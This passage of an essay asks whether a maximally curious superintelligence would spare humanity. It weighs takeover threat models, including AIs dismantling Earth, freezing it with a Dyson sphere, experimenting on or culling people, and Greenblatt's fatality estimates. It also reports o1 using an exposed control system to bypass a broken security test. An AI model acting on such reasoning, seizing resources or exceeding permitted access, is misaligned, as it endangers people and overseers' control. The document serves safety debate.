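If humanity is worth 2, humans lose however good the recording is, but if it is worth 40, they win only while s is below 0.75. The table shows the effect of better recordings. The second and third columns assume that humanity turns out to be worth 40, and the last gives the benefit of waiting before the AI knows humanity's worth.

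| Share captured by the recording | Keep living people | Record, then dismantle | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 46 | 0 |

If a recording captures half of what is interesting about humanity, the AI loses two thirds of its reason to wait. If the recording captures more than three quarters, the AI has no reason to keep people alive even in the good case, and so no reason to find out whether the good case is true.

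Musk's remark about seeing how humanity turns out is a partial answer, since an archive of the past contains nothing about that. So s must also measure how much of humanity's future the copy can supply. It might be very low for a library of every book and brain scan, but close to 1 for a faithful simulation. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strongest if human history is interesting mainly for what comes next, and if the only way to find out what comes next is to let it happen.

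### Rocks, robots and lizard-people

Both arguments for keeping humanity compare it with a rival use of Earth, and the worked example assumes that the rival use is worth 10. Musk's critics think he has never faced the possibility that the rival use is worth far more than humanity.

In February 2026, after Musk said that humans are more interesting than rocks, Patel objected that they are "not as interesting as the thing it could turn us into". Musk replied that most of what colonises the galaxy will be robots, but that many copies of the same robot would be less interesting than humanity. "You need not just scale, but also scope," he said. Patel then suggested that the AI could make "a million different varieties of robots" and keep humans on Earth as well. In the same sentence he asked who would be in control, and Musk answered only that question.

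Musk has continued to compare humanity with lifeless things, such as the dead universe in his interview with Isaacson. Humanity is easily more interesting than those, but a maximiser would also compare it with every other arrangement of the same atoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why this matters in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, also on their book's website. They imagine an AI that cares about symmetry, because people are less likely to be charmed by that word than by "truth" or "beauty". The atoms in a human body could form something more symmetrical, and those in a civilisation could form factories that make symmetrical objects faster. The AI would therefore have little reason to keep humans for their matching left and right halves or for the many car wheels they make. They argue that the same is true of an AI that values truth, because if it wants as many true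 statements as possible, people are a poor way to produce them.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask the optimist to choose a definite quantity, such as information gain, and then to show that a free human society yields more of it than anything else that anyone could make from the same matter. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for being informative to a superintelligence, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they turned out to be the most informative option. Nobody, including Yudkowsky and Soares, has calculated how much information any alternative would yield, but their argument doesn't require a particular rival to humanity, since there are so many alternatives and only one has to yield more.

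Mowshowitz likewise objects that Musk considers trivial alternatives rather than maximisation. He adds that even an AI that wanted to observe people probably wouldn't get the most out of them by leaving them alone. It could rearrange their lives to make them more interesting to it, and he asks whether anyone would enjoy that.

In 2023 Alexander asked whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people. He did not know, but he wondered whether an AI that preferred lizard-people would kill all the humans and replace them. Even if the AI preferred humans at first, he expected lizard-people to appeal to it more after it had studied human flourishing for a thousand years.

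He also pointed out that the interesting part of a human might not be the part people care about, so something human could be more interesting than any replacement without people being better off. If the most complex and unpredictable thing about us turned out to be how our fingerprints form, while our food culture followed from a few taste receptors, the AI might grow a trillion human fingers in vats and feed people nutrient sludge.

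The one disadvantage of lizard-people is that an AI that designed them might already know what they would do, whereas it has to observe humans to find out. This is the best reason to think that found things could be more interesting than made ones, but it is weak, because simple rules can produce behaviour that their inventor cannot foresee. In the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few short rules, yet there is no general method for predicting whether a pattern will ever die out. An AI that wanted to be surprised could build similar systems with far richer rules.

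### Scope and scale

Before the Patel interview, Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wanted to expand the "scope and scale" of consciousness because doing so would help us understand the universe. In 2022, he had recommended having more children, and probably creating digital consciousness too, arguing that more people and more thinking mean more consciousness. In these earlier remarks, he described people as helping to understand the universe, but in his reply to Patel about robots, he described them mainly as something for an AI to watch.

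Humans think differently from a superintelligence, so they might notice things it misses. They also differ from its robots, which gives it something else to study. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the first suggestion in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*. They write that in chess, a human working with an AI now plays better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Even if a superintelligence did benefit from different points of view, it could design AI minds that were far more diverse than people and used much less energy.

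The second suggestion depends on Musk's claim that the extra robots would be identical. He is right that copies add very little. If a complete description of one robot takes a billion bits, describing a million identical ones takes only about 20 more, enough to state the number of copies. A million unrelated designs could take a million times as many bits as one. That is only an upper limit on what an observer could learn from them, because a long description may be mostly noise.

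There is no reason for the robots that might replace humans to be identical. Factories make identical robots because a single design is cheaper to build and repair, but an AI that built robots to learn from them would have an incentive to vary them. Mowshowitz asks, "why not make the AIs be different from each other?" If the AI values scope, as Musk hopes, it has even more reason to vary its creations. Humans, by contrast, all have roughly the same body and brain, and Musk finds many of them repetitive.

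The rest of Musk's reply, that destroying humanity would add very few robots, is stronger. If the AI already has most of the solar system to work with, it should compare humanity with the last and least useful batch of robots it could build.

For example, suppose an AI learns another 3,100 units each time it doubles the matter it uses for its creations. The other seven planets contain about 446 times as much matter as Earth. Going from one Earth mass to 446 takes about 8.8 doublings, so the AI learns roughly 27,300 units, or 61 for each Earth mass. If it then adds Earth, it gains only about 10 more, as in the earlier example. A humanity worth 40 units would exceed those 10 units, though it would fall well below the average of 61.

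Humans only have to be more interesting than the next thing the AI would make from Earth's matter after it has made all its better ones, not the most interesting thing that matter can become. Whether they are depends on how soon a superintelligence runs short of good ideas. If it runs out of ideas before it runs out of planets, humanity is worth keeping as something it did not invent. If each new society it builds teaches it as much as the last, Earth's matter stays valuable, and humans have to be more interesting than a new society built from it.

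An AI that wanted variety for its own sake might be more generous still. If it divided the planets' matter equally among a million kinds of mind, and humanity counted as one kind, humanity's share would have about 1/27 the mass of the Moon. That is billions of times the combined mass of everyone alive, but far less than the mass of the Earth.

But an AI that kept humans in its collection might not keep the people alive today. In the symmetry example, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the AI has an odd taste that does favour humans. It could still clone the most symmetrical person, or engineer better ones, and then store them all using as few resources as possible. A collector of interesting minds could likewise replace ordinary people with stranger ones and keep only as many as it needed. The argument from variety gives humans a better chance of surviving in some form than Musk's critics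 usually allow, but it does little to show that anyone now living would survive or enjoy their life if they did.

### Curious, but not a maximiser

The objection is strongest against a maximiser, but Musk may have in mind something more like a keen scientist. Few scientists would demolish their own street to build a larger laboratory, even if they expected to learn more that way.

One alternative to a maximiser is an agent that accepts any option that gives it enough. Suppose the AI in the worked example must decide today and requires at least 9 units. Keeping humanity offers 9.6 and dismantling Earth offers 10, so both are acceptable. The AI no longer has a reason to destroy people, but it has no reason to spare them either, so something else has to decide between the two. If it required at least 10 units, only dismantling Earth would be acceptable. A low threshold helps humans most if the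 AI can meet it elsewhere and leaving Earth alone is the easiest option.

The other alternative is an AI that is curious but also cares a little about people. Even Yudkowsky, a pessimist, agreed that an AI would need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them, according to the transcript of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless. In the example, if the AI had learned that humanity was worth only 2 units, it would give up 8 by not dismantling Earth, or about 0.03 per cent of the 27,300 units it could get from the other planets.

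If a recording captured half of humanity's worth, dismantling Earth would yield 11 units instead of 10, so the AI would give up 9 units by sparing it, slightly more than without the recording. Care for people matters most if they turn out to be boring, because if humanity proved to be worth 40 units, sparing Earth would be worth 10 units more than dismantling it even with the same recording, and the AI would need no extra care to spare it.

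An AI that values the existence of the human species could satisfy that value with the critic's space station. It would have to value the eight billion people themselves to leave them in their homes, and their freedom as well to let them run their own affairs. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that a preference for truth, or for anything else that is not about people, will not make an AI value people or their freedom.

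Curiosity could reduce how much an AI would need to care about people's welfare to spare them, because an AI that found people fairly interesting would give up less by doing so than one that found them dull. But somebody would still have to make the AI care, and Musk first recommended curiosity as a way to avoid having to program morality.

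## Would it lose interest in humans and leave for space?

Musk's argument depends on humans staying interesting. Schmidhuber thinks they won't, but he is fairly optimistic about the outcome. He predicts that AIs will study people until they understand them, then go where most of the matter and energy is. Humans would survive because the AIs would be more interested in other things than in interfering with them. If he is right, people could be safe even after an AI lost interest in them.

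### What Schmidhuber expects

Schmidhuber has made this argument for more than a decade, with changes of emphasis. In a March 2015 Reddit Q&A, collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he guessed that humans have no lasting way of controlling curious systems much smarter than themselves. But he hoped for few conflicts, because creatures are mostly interested in those they can compete or collaborate with. Very smart AIs would therefore care about one another, as politicians do about other politicians and goats about other goats. He also asked why advanced robots should care much for "our puny territory", since oxygen makes many robots rust and Earth gets less than a billionth of the Sun's light. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he gave the same reason for not being afraid.

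In *Falling Walls* (Scientific American, 2017), Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that a minority of AIs will go on studying life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", while the majority will prefer the opportunities in space. He expected that majority to build self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt and beyond, transform the solar system, and fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years.

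Juergen Schmidhuber gives the clearest version of the argument that AIs would lose interest in humans in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*. He says AIs will at first want to understand life and the civilisation they came from completely, but "once they understand it, they lose interest." After that, he says, their best sources of information will be other AIs. The loss of interest follows from his definition of interest as compression progress, which ends when there is nothing left to learn.

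Other statements by Schmidhuber sound warmer. In December 2017, The Hindu published an interview with him under the headline *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017). In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) told an audience that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilisation, though only specialists, the AI historians, will want all the details. Scarfe (2025), in *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, summarises an interview in which Schmidhuber argued that this fascination will motivate AIs to protect life. The statements are compatible if AIs are strongly interested in humans early on and a few historians keep a milder interest. In May 2026, he told an audience in Rovinj that humanity may be the beginning of the evolution of intelligence and not its final stage, according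 to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking* (2026).

Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks neglect offers some safety, at least eventually. He told Lex Fridman that "at least in the long run" there seems to be "some sort of protection" in the AIs' lack of interest. That leaves out the short run, when the AIs are still nearby and curious. He was more pessimistic around 2011, when he said in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that all attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their AIs goals that conflict with those of humans. Physics and the supply of resources would then determine which goals help an AI to multiply. His forecast includes no reason for the successful AIs to leave Earth's resources alone.

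### Spreading is different from leaving

An AI can copy itself, so it can go to space and also stay on Earth. Schmidhuber has good grounds for saying that most resources are in space and that AIs will go and get them, but it doesn't follow that they will ignore the resources on Earth.

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI need not choose between the Sun's energy and the energy stored in living things. It can take both if the biosphere holds more energy than collecting it would use. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the planet receives from the Sun in ten days, an amount the Sun emits in 0.0004 seconds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who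 replied to Soares, considers the gain negligible.

But an AI could kill people without wanting them as fuel. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. Schmidhuber himself expects AIs to collect the sunlight that now goes to waste. In a keynote reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said of the light that misses Earth, "It's not going to stay like that." AIs could collect that light without blocking Earth's share, but someone would have to leave a gap for Earth and maintain it.

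Earth's closeness to where the AI starts also puts it at risk. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun is 8 light-minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, while the next star is about 4.25 light-years away. An expanding AI would therefore have to take everything it used from this solar system for years.

Within the solar system, Schmidhuber is probably right that asteroids would be used early, because lifting material off them takes very little energy. But the asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. If a robot economy doubled in size every year, it would need as much matter as Earth contains about eleven years after using up the belt, and as much as all the other planets combined about nine years after that. Plentiful material elsewhere would therefore delay the demand for Earth's material but not remove it.

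Gravity wouldn't protect Earth for long either. If the planet is treated as a uniform ball, pulling it apart would take roughly 2.2 × 10³² joules. The Sun emits that much energy in about a week, although the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about 41 million years to supply it.

Christiano thinks people are more likely to die from climate damage than from anything an AI builds around the Sun. An AI that industrialised as fast as it could would wreck the climate with its by-products long before it finished such a project. Its first mines, factories and power stations would presumably be on Earth, because the AI and its machines would start there.

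Apart from the question of resources, Soares argues that humans could pose a threat, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to take humans apart than to watch them for ever. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion estimated that several superintelligent guards for each human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

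An AI might well have the resources to post guards over people, but then it would no longer be neglecting them. It would have to stay, watch what they build and stop them when necessary. People might live comfortably under this arrangement, but they would not govern themselves in anything that mattered to the AI.

A further difficulty with Schmidhuber's forecast is that he expects trillions of different AIs. Lack of interest protects Earth only if every AI able to take it is uninterested. If a million such AIs each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wanting Earth's matter, the chance that at least one wanted it would be about 63 per cent. Variety could also help, because the AI historians might defend the planet they study. But if the AIs compete for resources, as he expects, those that leave a planet unused are at a disadvantage.

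### What it would cost to spare Earth

The Sun shines equally in all directions. At Earth's distance, d, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the planet's radius, so its share of the light is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6.37 million metres and orbits about 149.6 billion metres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. In a year, Earth receives as much light as the Sun emits in about 14 thousandths of a second.

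Musk makes a similar argument about scale when he says that eliminating humanity would add very few robots. Whether he is right depends on which resources the AI takes. The figures in the table are based on an assumed population of eight billion people who, on average, weigh 50 kilograms and use 100 watts each.

| | People's bodies alone | The whole Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mass of all the planets | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
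| Share of the Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Musk's remark is right about human bodies, but people also need somewhere to live. To leave them where they are, the AI has to leave Earth's matter unused. Earth has about 1/450 of the planets' total mass, and more than ten trillion times the mass of all human bodies.

Even the smallest number in the table may not be small enough for a superintelligence to spare Earth. Yudkowsky's 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, answers the argument that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. It compares Earth's share of sunlight to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which is $77.18 of what Yudkowsky put at $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77.18, but he won't, because he doesn't want to. Likewise, an AI that gives no weight to humanity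 would lose a little energy and gain nothing by leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight.

People might be able to trade with a superintelligence for sunlight. Economists have shown that a country can gain from trading even with a neighbour that is worse at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives the example of two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the better producer needs 26 hours and the worse one 50. If each concentrates on what it does relatively well and they trade, they need 25 and 45. He accepts the arithmetic but notes that it assumes both countries continue to exist whatever happens. Horses had no such guarantee when cars arrived, because their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

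A curious AI would at least want the information people have. But Yudkowsky's answer applies here too. The AI would leave people their sunlight only if it learned more from what they did with it than it could by using the light itself.

A few gigawatts would run a great many computers, which raises the question of why a superintelligence would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that if a company built an AI that settled in the woods with one solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also cites OpenAI's o1 as an example of persistence. OpenAI tested o1 on a computer-security puzzle, but the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a control system left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that output the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI to solve hard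 problems also trains it to keep looking for ways to do better.

The example shows persistence at an assigned task, which is a more modest goal than acquiring a star's energy. A curiosity drive makes that larger ambition more plausible, because a system that maximises learning has no obvious point at which it would have learned enough. With more energy, it could run more experiments and build larger telescopes.

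Yudkowsky also points out that the size of the solar system adds very little to the optimist's argument. An AI that cared about people could keep them all alive on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it wouldn't need a whole solar system. The system's size does mean, however, that the AI wouldn't have to care as much about people to keep them alive, and the pessimists' critics build on this.

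### How little concern would be enough?

Christiano estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. With so little to gain, he argues, even tiny preferences about people, for or against, would matter more than the resources. He puts a trillionth of the world's resources at $100 a year, and human societies already spend more than that on all sorts of goals, including protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. AIs probably won't have neat, simple preferences either. He finds it hard to be confident that one would not care at all about the civilisation that created it.

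He therefore puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than 99 per cent. His main worry is conflict. If AIs are fighting one another, a delay of a few days could make one of them lose the war, even if it would make almost no difference to their society in the long run.

Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care about humans even slightly, and keep caring as it gets smarter, is almost as hard as getting it to share human values in general. He grants that an AI may well end up caring a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he expects it to build an improved version of that thing. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might re-engineer wild animals to end their suffering. They might be pleased with the result, but it would no longer be the nature they had set out to preserve.

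Another participant in that discussion suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, a kind of concern that avoids this problem. It would see no reason to create humans if there were none, but it would avoid violating the boundaries of those that exist. That would protect the people alive now, and it is closer to the neglect Schmidhuber hopes for than love or curiosity would be.

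The two sides also mean different things by caring slightly. One critic argued that an AI with a slight liking for humans would still choose whatever it liked more. In the critic's example, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit budget on apples. Sparing Earth might mean giving up a billionth of the galaxies the AI could reach, but that could be a whole galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars.

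Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he means the other sort of caring, where an agent will give up a billionth of its resources however rich it becomes. He thinks most people care in this way, and that even those who try to maximise the good would probably not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy. He agreed that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not care in this way, because it would make no difference to such an AI that humans were here first.

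### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimated how many people an AI takeover would kill in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), which he described as low-effort notes on a speculative topic. If AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he expects that about half of the people now alive would die, and he gives a 25 per cent chance that everyone would. He counts it as death to scan people into computers against their will, unless they would accept it on reflection, or to change them so much that they become different people.

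His main reason for hope is that AIs would give up very little by sparing people. The largest loss would come from slowing their expansion to avoid killing people, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Delay matters because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of everything they could eventually have. A rough check supports this, since a year is less than a ten-billionth of the universe's present age.

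Greenblatt guesses at an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a tiny motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a tiny motive is not enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were impatient, were locked in an industrial race with one another, or never got round to such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough. He then raises the odds of survival a little, because some AIs might care about people much more and others might not want to expand fast.

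He considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about a quarter of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Together, the three causes give roughly a 25 per cent chance of extinction. If humanity escapes extinction, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings the overall expected death toll to about half of all people. In an earlier comment in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50 per cent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, but he later lowered that to about 20 per cent.

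Even AIs that aren't kind might have this tiny motive to keep people alive, because somebody else, such as aliens they meet later, would reward them for it. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. He told a reader that about 60 per cent of his hope came from trade of some kind and 40 per cent from the AIs' own preferences.

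Critics dispute Greenblatt's 85 per cent estimate of the chance that AIs would care at least a little about people. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with only about 1 per cent for preferences picked up in training. The reader reasoned that developers who knew how to make an AI care about people in a way that survived superintelligence would probably have prevented the takeover too. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 12.5 lowers the chance that a small motive exists and suffices from about 70 per cent to 10. Most of the disagreement about how many people would die comes from different guesses about whether AIs would care at all.

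Another critic doubts that the death toll would be anywhere near halfway between nobody and everybody. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The critic likewise expects people either to stop a hostile AI early or to lose the armies, hospitals and power grids that keep them alive. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a new reason to kill them all. This critic expects about 89 per cent of people to die if an AI takes over.

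Greenblatt argues that human coups usually kill few people, and that bloodshed often makes them harder to carry out. One reader objected that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule. A curious AI might need people to study, but only until it had learned what it wanted.

None of these estimates is specifically about curious AIs. A curious AI that worked exactly as Musk intended would not be misaligned in Greenblatt's sense, even if it took control of everything. But Greenblatt's reasoning about costs applies to any AI that takes control, and he agrees with Soares that a takeover would leave humans without power even if they survived.

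### Would curiosity supply the concern?

While an AI is still learning from people, curiosity could lead it to leave them sunlight, just as slight concern could. It would give up so little by doing so that this might last a long time. In the last section's example, an AI learned 3,100 units each time it doubled the matter it used, and humanity was worth 2 units if it turned out dull. Suppose the AI also learns 3,100 units from each doubling of its energy. It would then learn about 0.000002 units from the last 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the fraction that reaches Earth, which is a millionth of what even dull humans would be worth.

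Even if the AI's interest in humans faded, it might justify the resources needed to preserve them for a long time. In the coin example from the second section, the amount an observer learned from each flip was inversely proportional to the number of flips so far. If the AI lost interest in people at the same rate, it would have to make a million times as many observations before its interest fell a millionfold. But a superintelligence could make observations very quickly, and Schmidhuber expects AIs to eventually understand people completely. Curiosity would then no longer justify using any resources to preserve them.

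Sparing Earth's material is harder to justify than sparing its sunlight. In the same example, the material was worth 10 units to the AI, so an AI that valued humanity at only 2 would leave a gap for the sunlight but would still want the planet. It could have the planet and keep humanity by moving people somewhere smaller. Greenblatt notes that a very weak motive to keep humans alive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans while it kept them in a shelter. Leaving Earth intact takes more resources than the shelter, and running people as computer programs could take fewer than either.

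The example also favors humans by assuming that the AI learns less from each extra unit of energy. If learning is instead proportional to energy, one part in 2.2 billion of the sunlight yields the same fraction of the learning, and people gain no advantage from needing so little. The AI would have to learn more per watt from people than from its own projects, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would not.

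Timing may be the best argument on the other side. Earth would be in most danger at the start, when most of the AI's industry was still here. According to Schmidhuber, AIs will also find life most fascinating then. A curious AI might therefore accept a year's delay to avoid ruining its most interesting subject, and by the time it lost interest, it might have built most of its factories elsewhere. It would still have no reason to leave Earth's matter unused later, but people would have gained some years and perhaps a chance to leave or find another protector.

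Soares uses horses to distinguish interest from concern. Their numbers fell sharply once cars replaced them, and those that remain are here because some people enjoy having them around. An owner who is fond of a horse doesn't sell it after learning everything about it. Curiosity doesn't give an AI this fondness, because a curious AI enjoys the learning itself.

An AI could be curious and also care slightly about people. Christiano's case for slight concern depends on AIs having a messy mix of motives, some left over from training on human writing. But an AI with such a mix is not maximally curious. The more fully its developers made curiosity its only final goal, the less likely it would be to still care about people after losing interest in them.

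## Would it watch people, experiment on them or keep only recordings?

Even if an AI never lost interest in humans, their lives would depend on how it chose to study them. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Scott Alexander gives the example of fruit flies, which fascinate plenty of researchers, though "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies."

The AI could watch people without disturbing them, run experiments on them, keep a few in captivity, scan their brains, or simulate them on a computer. It could also switch from one method to another.

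| Method | What it can teach | What it costs the AI | What it does to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed observation | What people do of their own accord, and what happens next | The use of Earth's matter and sunlight, and a long wait | They keep their freedom and their misfortunes |
| Controlled experiment | What causes what | The same, plus some loss of natural behaviour | Anything from a free gift to torture |
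| Small captive sample | Biology, psychology and life in small groups | Food and shelter for a few thousand | The captives lose their freedom, and the AI no longer needs anyone else |
| Brain scans | How each brain is arranged at one moment | The scanning, then storage | Nothing or death, depending on the scanner |
| Simulation | What would have happened under other conditions | Computing power, and mistakes if the model is wrong | Nothing to the living in itself, but perhaps a great deal to the simulated |

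Observing people takes as long as their lives do, which could be a serious drawback for a fast mind. A simulation running a million times faster than real life would cover a century in about 53 minutes.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose the AI follows 2,000 elderly people for ten years, half of whom own a dog. Of the dog owners, 18 per cent die, compared with 42 per cent of the others, so owning a dog seems to save lives.

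In fact the dogs don't affect who dies. Half of the 2,000 people were fit at the start and half were frail. Fit people are more likely to get a dog, so 800 of the owners are fit and 200 are frail, while 200 of the people without dogs are fit and 800 are frail. One in ten of the fit people die and half of the frail people do, whether or not they own a dog. That makes 80 + 100 = 180 deaths among the owners and 20 + 400 = 420 among the rest. Statisticians call frailty a confounder because it affects both who gets a dog and who dies.

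If the AI can see who is frail, it can compare like with like. It works out the death rate it would find if it gave everybody a dog. Statisticians write this with the word "do", to distinguish giving people dogs from finding people who already have them:

P(death | do(dog)) = Σ P(death | dog, health) × P(health) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

The sum runs over the fit and the frail. For people without dogs it also comes to 0.3, so the apparent benefit disappears.

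Now suppose the AI cannot measure frailty. It has two theories, that dogs save lives and that some hidden trait explains the whole difference. Both predict that 18 per cent of owners and 42 per cent of the others will die, in this group and in every similar one, so watching another million people would give it no information about which theory is right. But it could assign dogs by tossing a coin. If dogs save lives, the death rates will again be 18 and 42 per cent, and if a hidden trait is responsible, both groups will have a rate of about 30 per cent. An AI that thought the theories equally likely would gain almost exactly 1 bit of information from this experiment. An AI that cares only about learning therefore has a reason to interfere in people's lives, even if it has no desire to be cruel.

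A superintelligence would need experiments less often than human scientists do. It might detect frailty from the way somebody climbs stairs, and it could look for cases where people have already been assigned to groups at random. Economists have used the Vietnam War draft lottery in the United States this way to find out how military service affects later earnings.

Some conditions hardly ever arise by chance, though. Herodotus tells of an Egyptian king, Psammetichus, who wanted to know which people was the oldest. He gave two newborns to a shepherd, ordered that nobody speak in their hearing, and waited for their first word. Watching ordinary families would not have shown him the first word of a child who had never heard speech.

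### Control groups, tanks and dissection

Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer as a control group. Or the AI might find neither condition very interesting and keep people in tanks to experiment on them in various ways.

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the question. Distinguishing a death rate of 30 per cent from one of 25 per cent, with the error rates medical researchers usually accept, takes about 1,250 people in each of two groups. The total of 2,500 is one in every 3.2 million people alive. An AI curious about bodies and minds could leave nearly everyone out of any one experiment.

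An AI studying countries would have only about 200 to experiment on. To learn how wealth affects politics, it might end poverty in half of them and withhold help from the rest. It might stop ageing in a small elite to see how a ruling class uses its power when its members never die. Experiments like these could involve everyone on Earth, so splitting humanity in half makes more sense for studying societies than for studying individuals. Researchers in an ordinary trial leave the control group alone, so the half that got no help might suffer more from neglect than from anything the AI did to it, but an AI that was curious about suffering would have to cause some.

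Alexander also doubts that keeping human society intact is an efficient way to study humans. The AI might dissect a few thousand of them, learn the basic principles, and simulate the rest in contrived situations. Crude simulations might be enough to answer its questions, perhaps as simple as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than sets of preferences about traffic.

Keeping a few thousand people alive would take the AI few more resources than dissecting them. Five thousand people need about 500 kilowatts of food energy, roughly the power of one large lorry engine, although growing the food and running their shelter would take more. The AI could repeat its tests on them and on their children. But it would be learning about people in captivity, and once no one lived outside captivity, it could not be sure how much of that applied to free people.

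### What interference spoils

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. If they learned that a superintelligence was experimenting on them, it might never again find anyone who behaved naturally. It could not undo that, so the economists' argument for delaying irreversible decisions applies. A careful AI would watch people until watching no longer taught it much, and only then experiment on them.

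An undisturbed civilisation may also produce more new ideas. If the AI taught people its own physics and told them how to run their cities, it would mostly get its own ideas back, whereas people left alone might try things it would never have thought of. This is probably the best reason a pure learner could have to respect human freedom as well as human life. Of the five methods, only undisturbed observation needs people to keep governing themselves, although harmless scans and simulations would not stop them from doing so.

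But the AI could interfere without anybody noticing. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that nearly 700,000 users saw, to find out whether the users' own posts would change. They changed very slightly, and the public learned of the experiment only when the researchers published it two years later. A superintelligence could hide its experiments far better and keep some regions untouched for comparison.

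An AI that refuses to interfere with people must also refuse to help them. About 60 million people die every year, and if the AI could save most of them, doing so would change the civilisation it was trying to observe.

### Zoos and black holes

The astronomer John Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent alien life may be common and that we never meet it because it has set us aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo". If he is right, minds much more capable than ours have found Earth and chosen to leave it alone, which is roughly what Musk hopes an AI would do.

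Ball's later note, *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, lists ten possibilities. These include that aliens might not exist, or might know about us and not care. They might also study us discreetly, meddle now and then, or be growing us as a laboratory experiment, which Ball calls the Petri-dish hypothesis. He reasons that if somebody could squash us and has not, either we are "more valuable to him alive than squashed" or we are not getting in the way. His own guess is that a few alien scientists study us and the rest of their society has never heard of us. He compares us to an army ant that the biologist E. O. Wilson knows and cares about but Bill Clinton does not.

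The zoo hypothesis, that aliens know about Earth but avoid contact, is weak evidence about how an AI would treat people. We would also see no contact if there were no aliens, and if aliens had destroyed us, we would not be here to observe it. The hypothesis also requires every civilisation that could reach us to follow a rule against contact, since a single dissenter could break it. And a superintelligence that people had built could not hide from them as aliens could, because it would begin on Earth, among people who knew it was there and probably relied on it.

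Even if Ball's hypothesis is true, it gives individuals no reason to expect help. Roughly 100 billion people have died since our species appeared, and no one has noticed the observers saving any of them. The observers may be protecting our civilisation or only watching it.

*The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) gives a reason to think such observers could be patient. Our civilisation's 10,000 years would be 1 per cent of the lifetime of a million-year-old civilisation, just as a century is 1 per cent of ours, and human scientists already keep some records going for more than a century. But a new superintelligence would not be a million years old, and it might think so fast that a human lifetime seemed very long.

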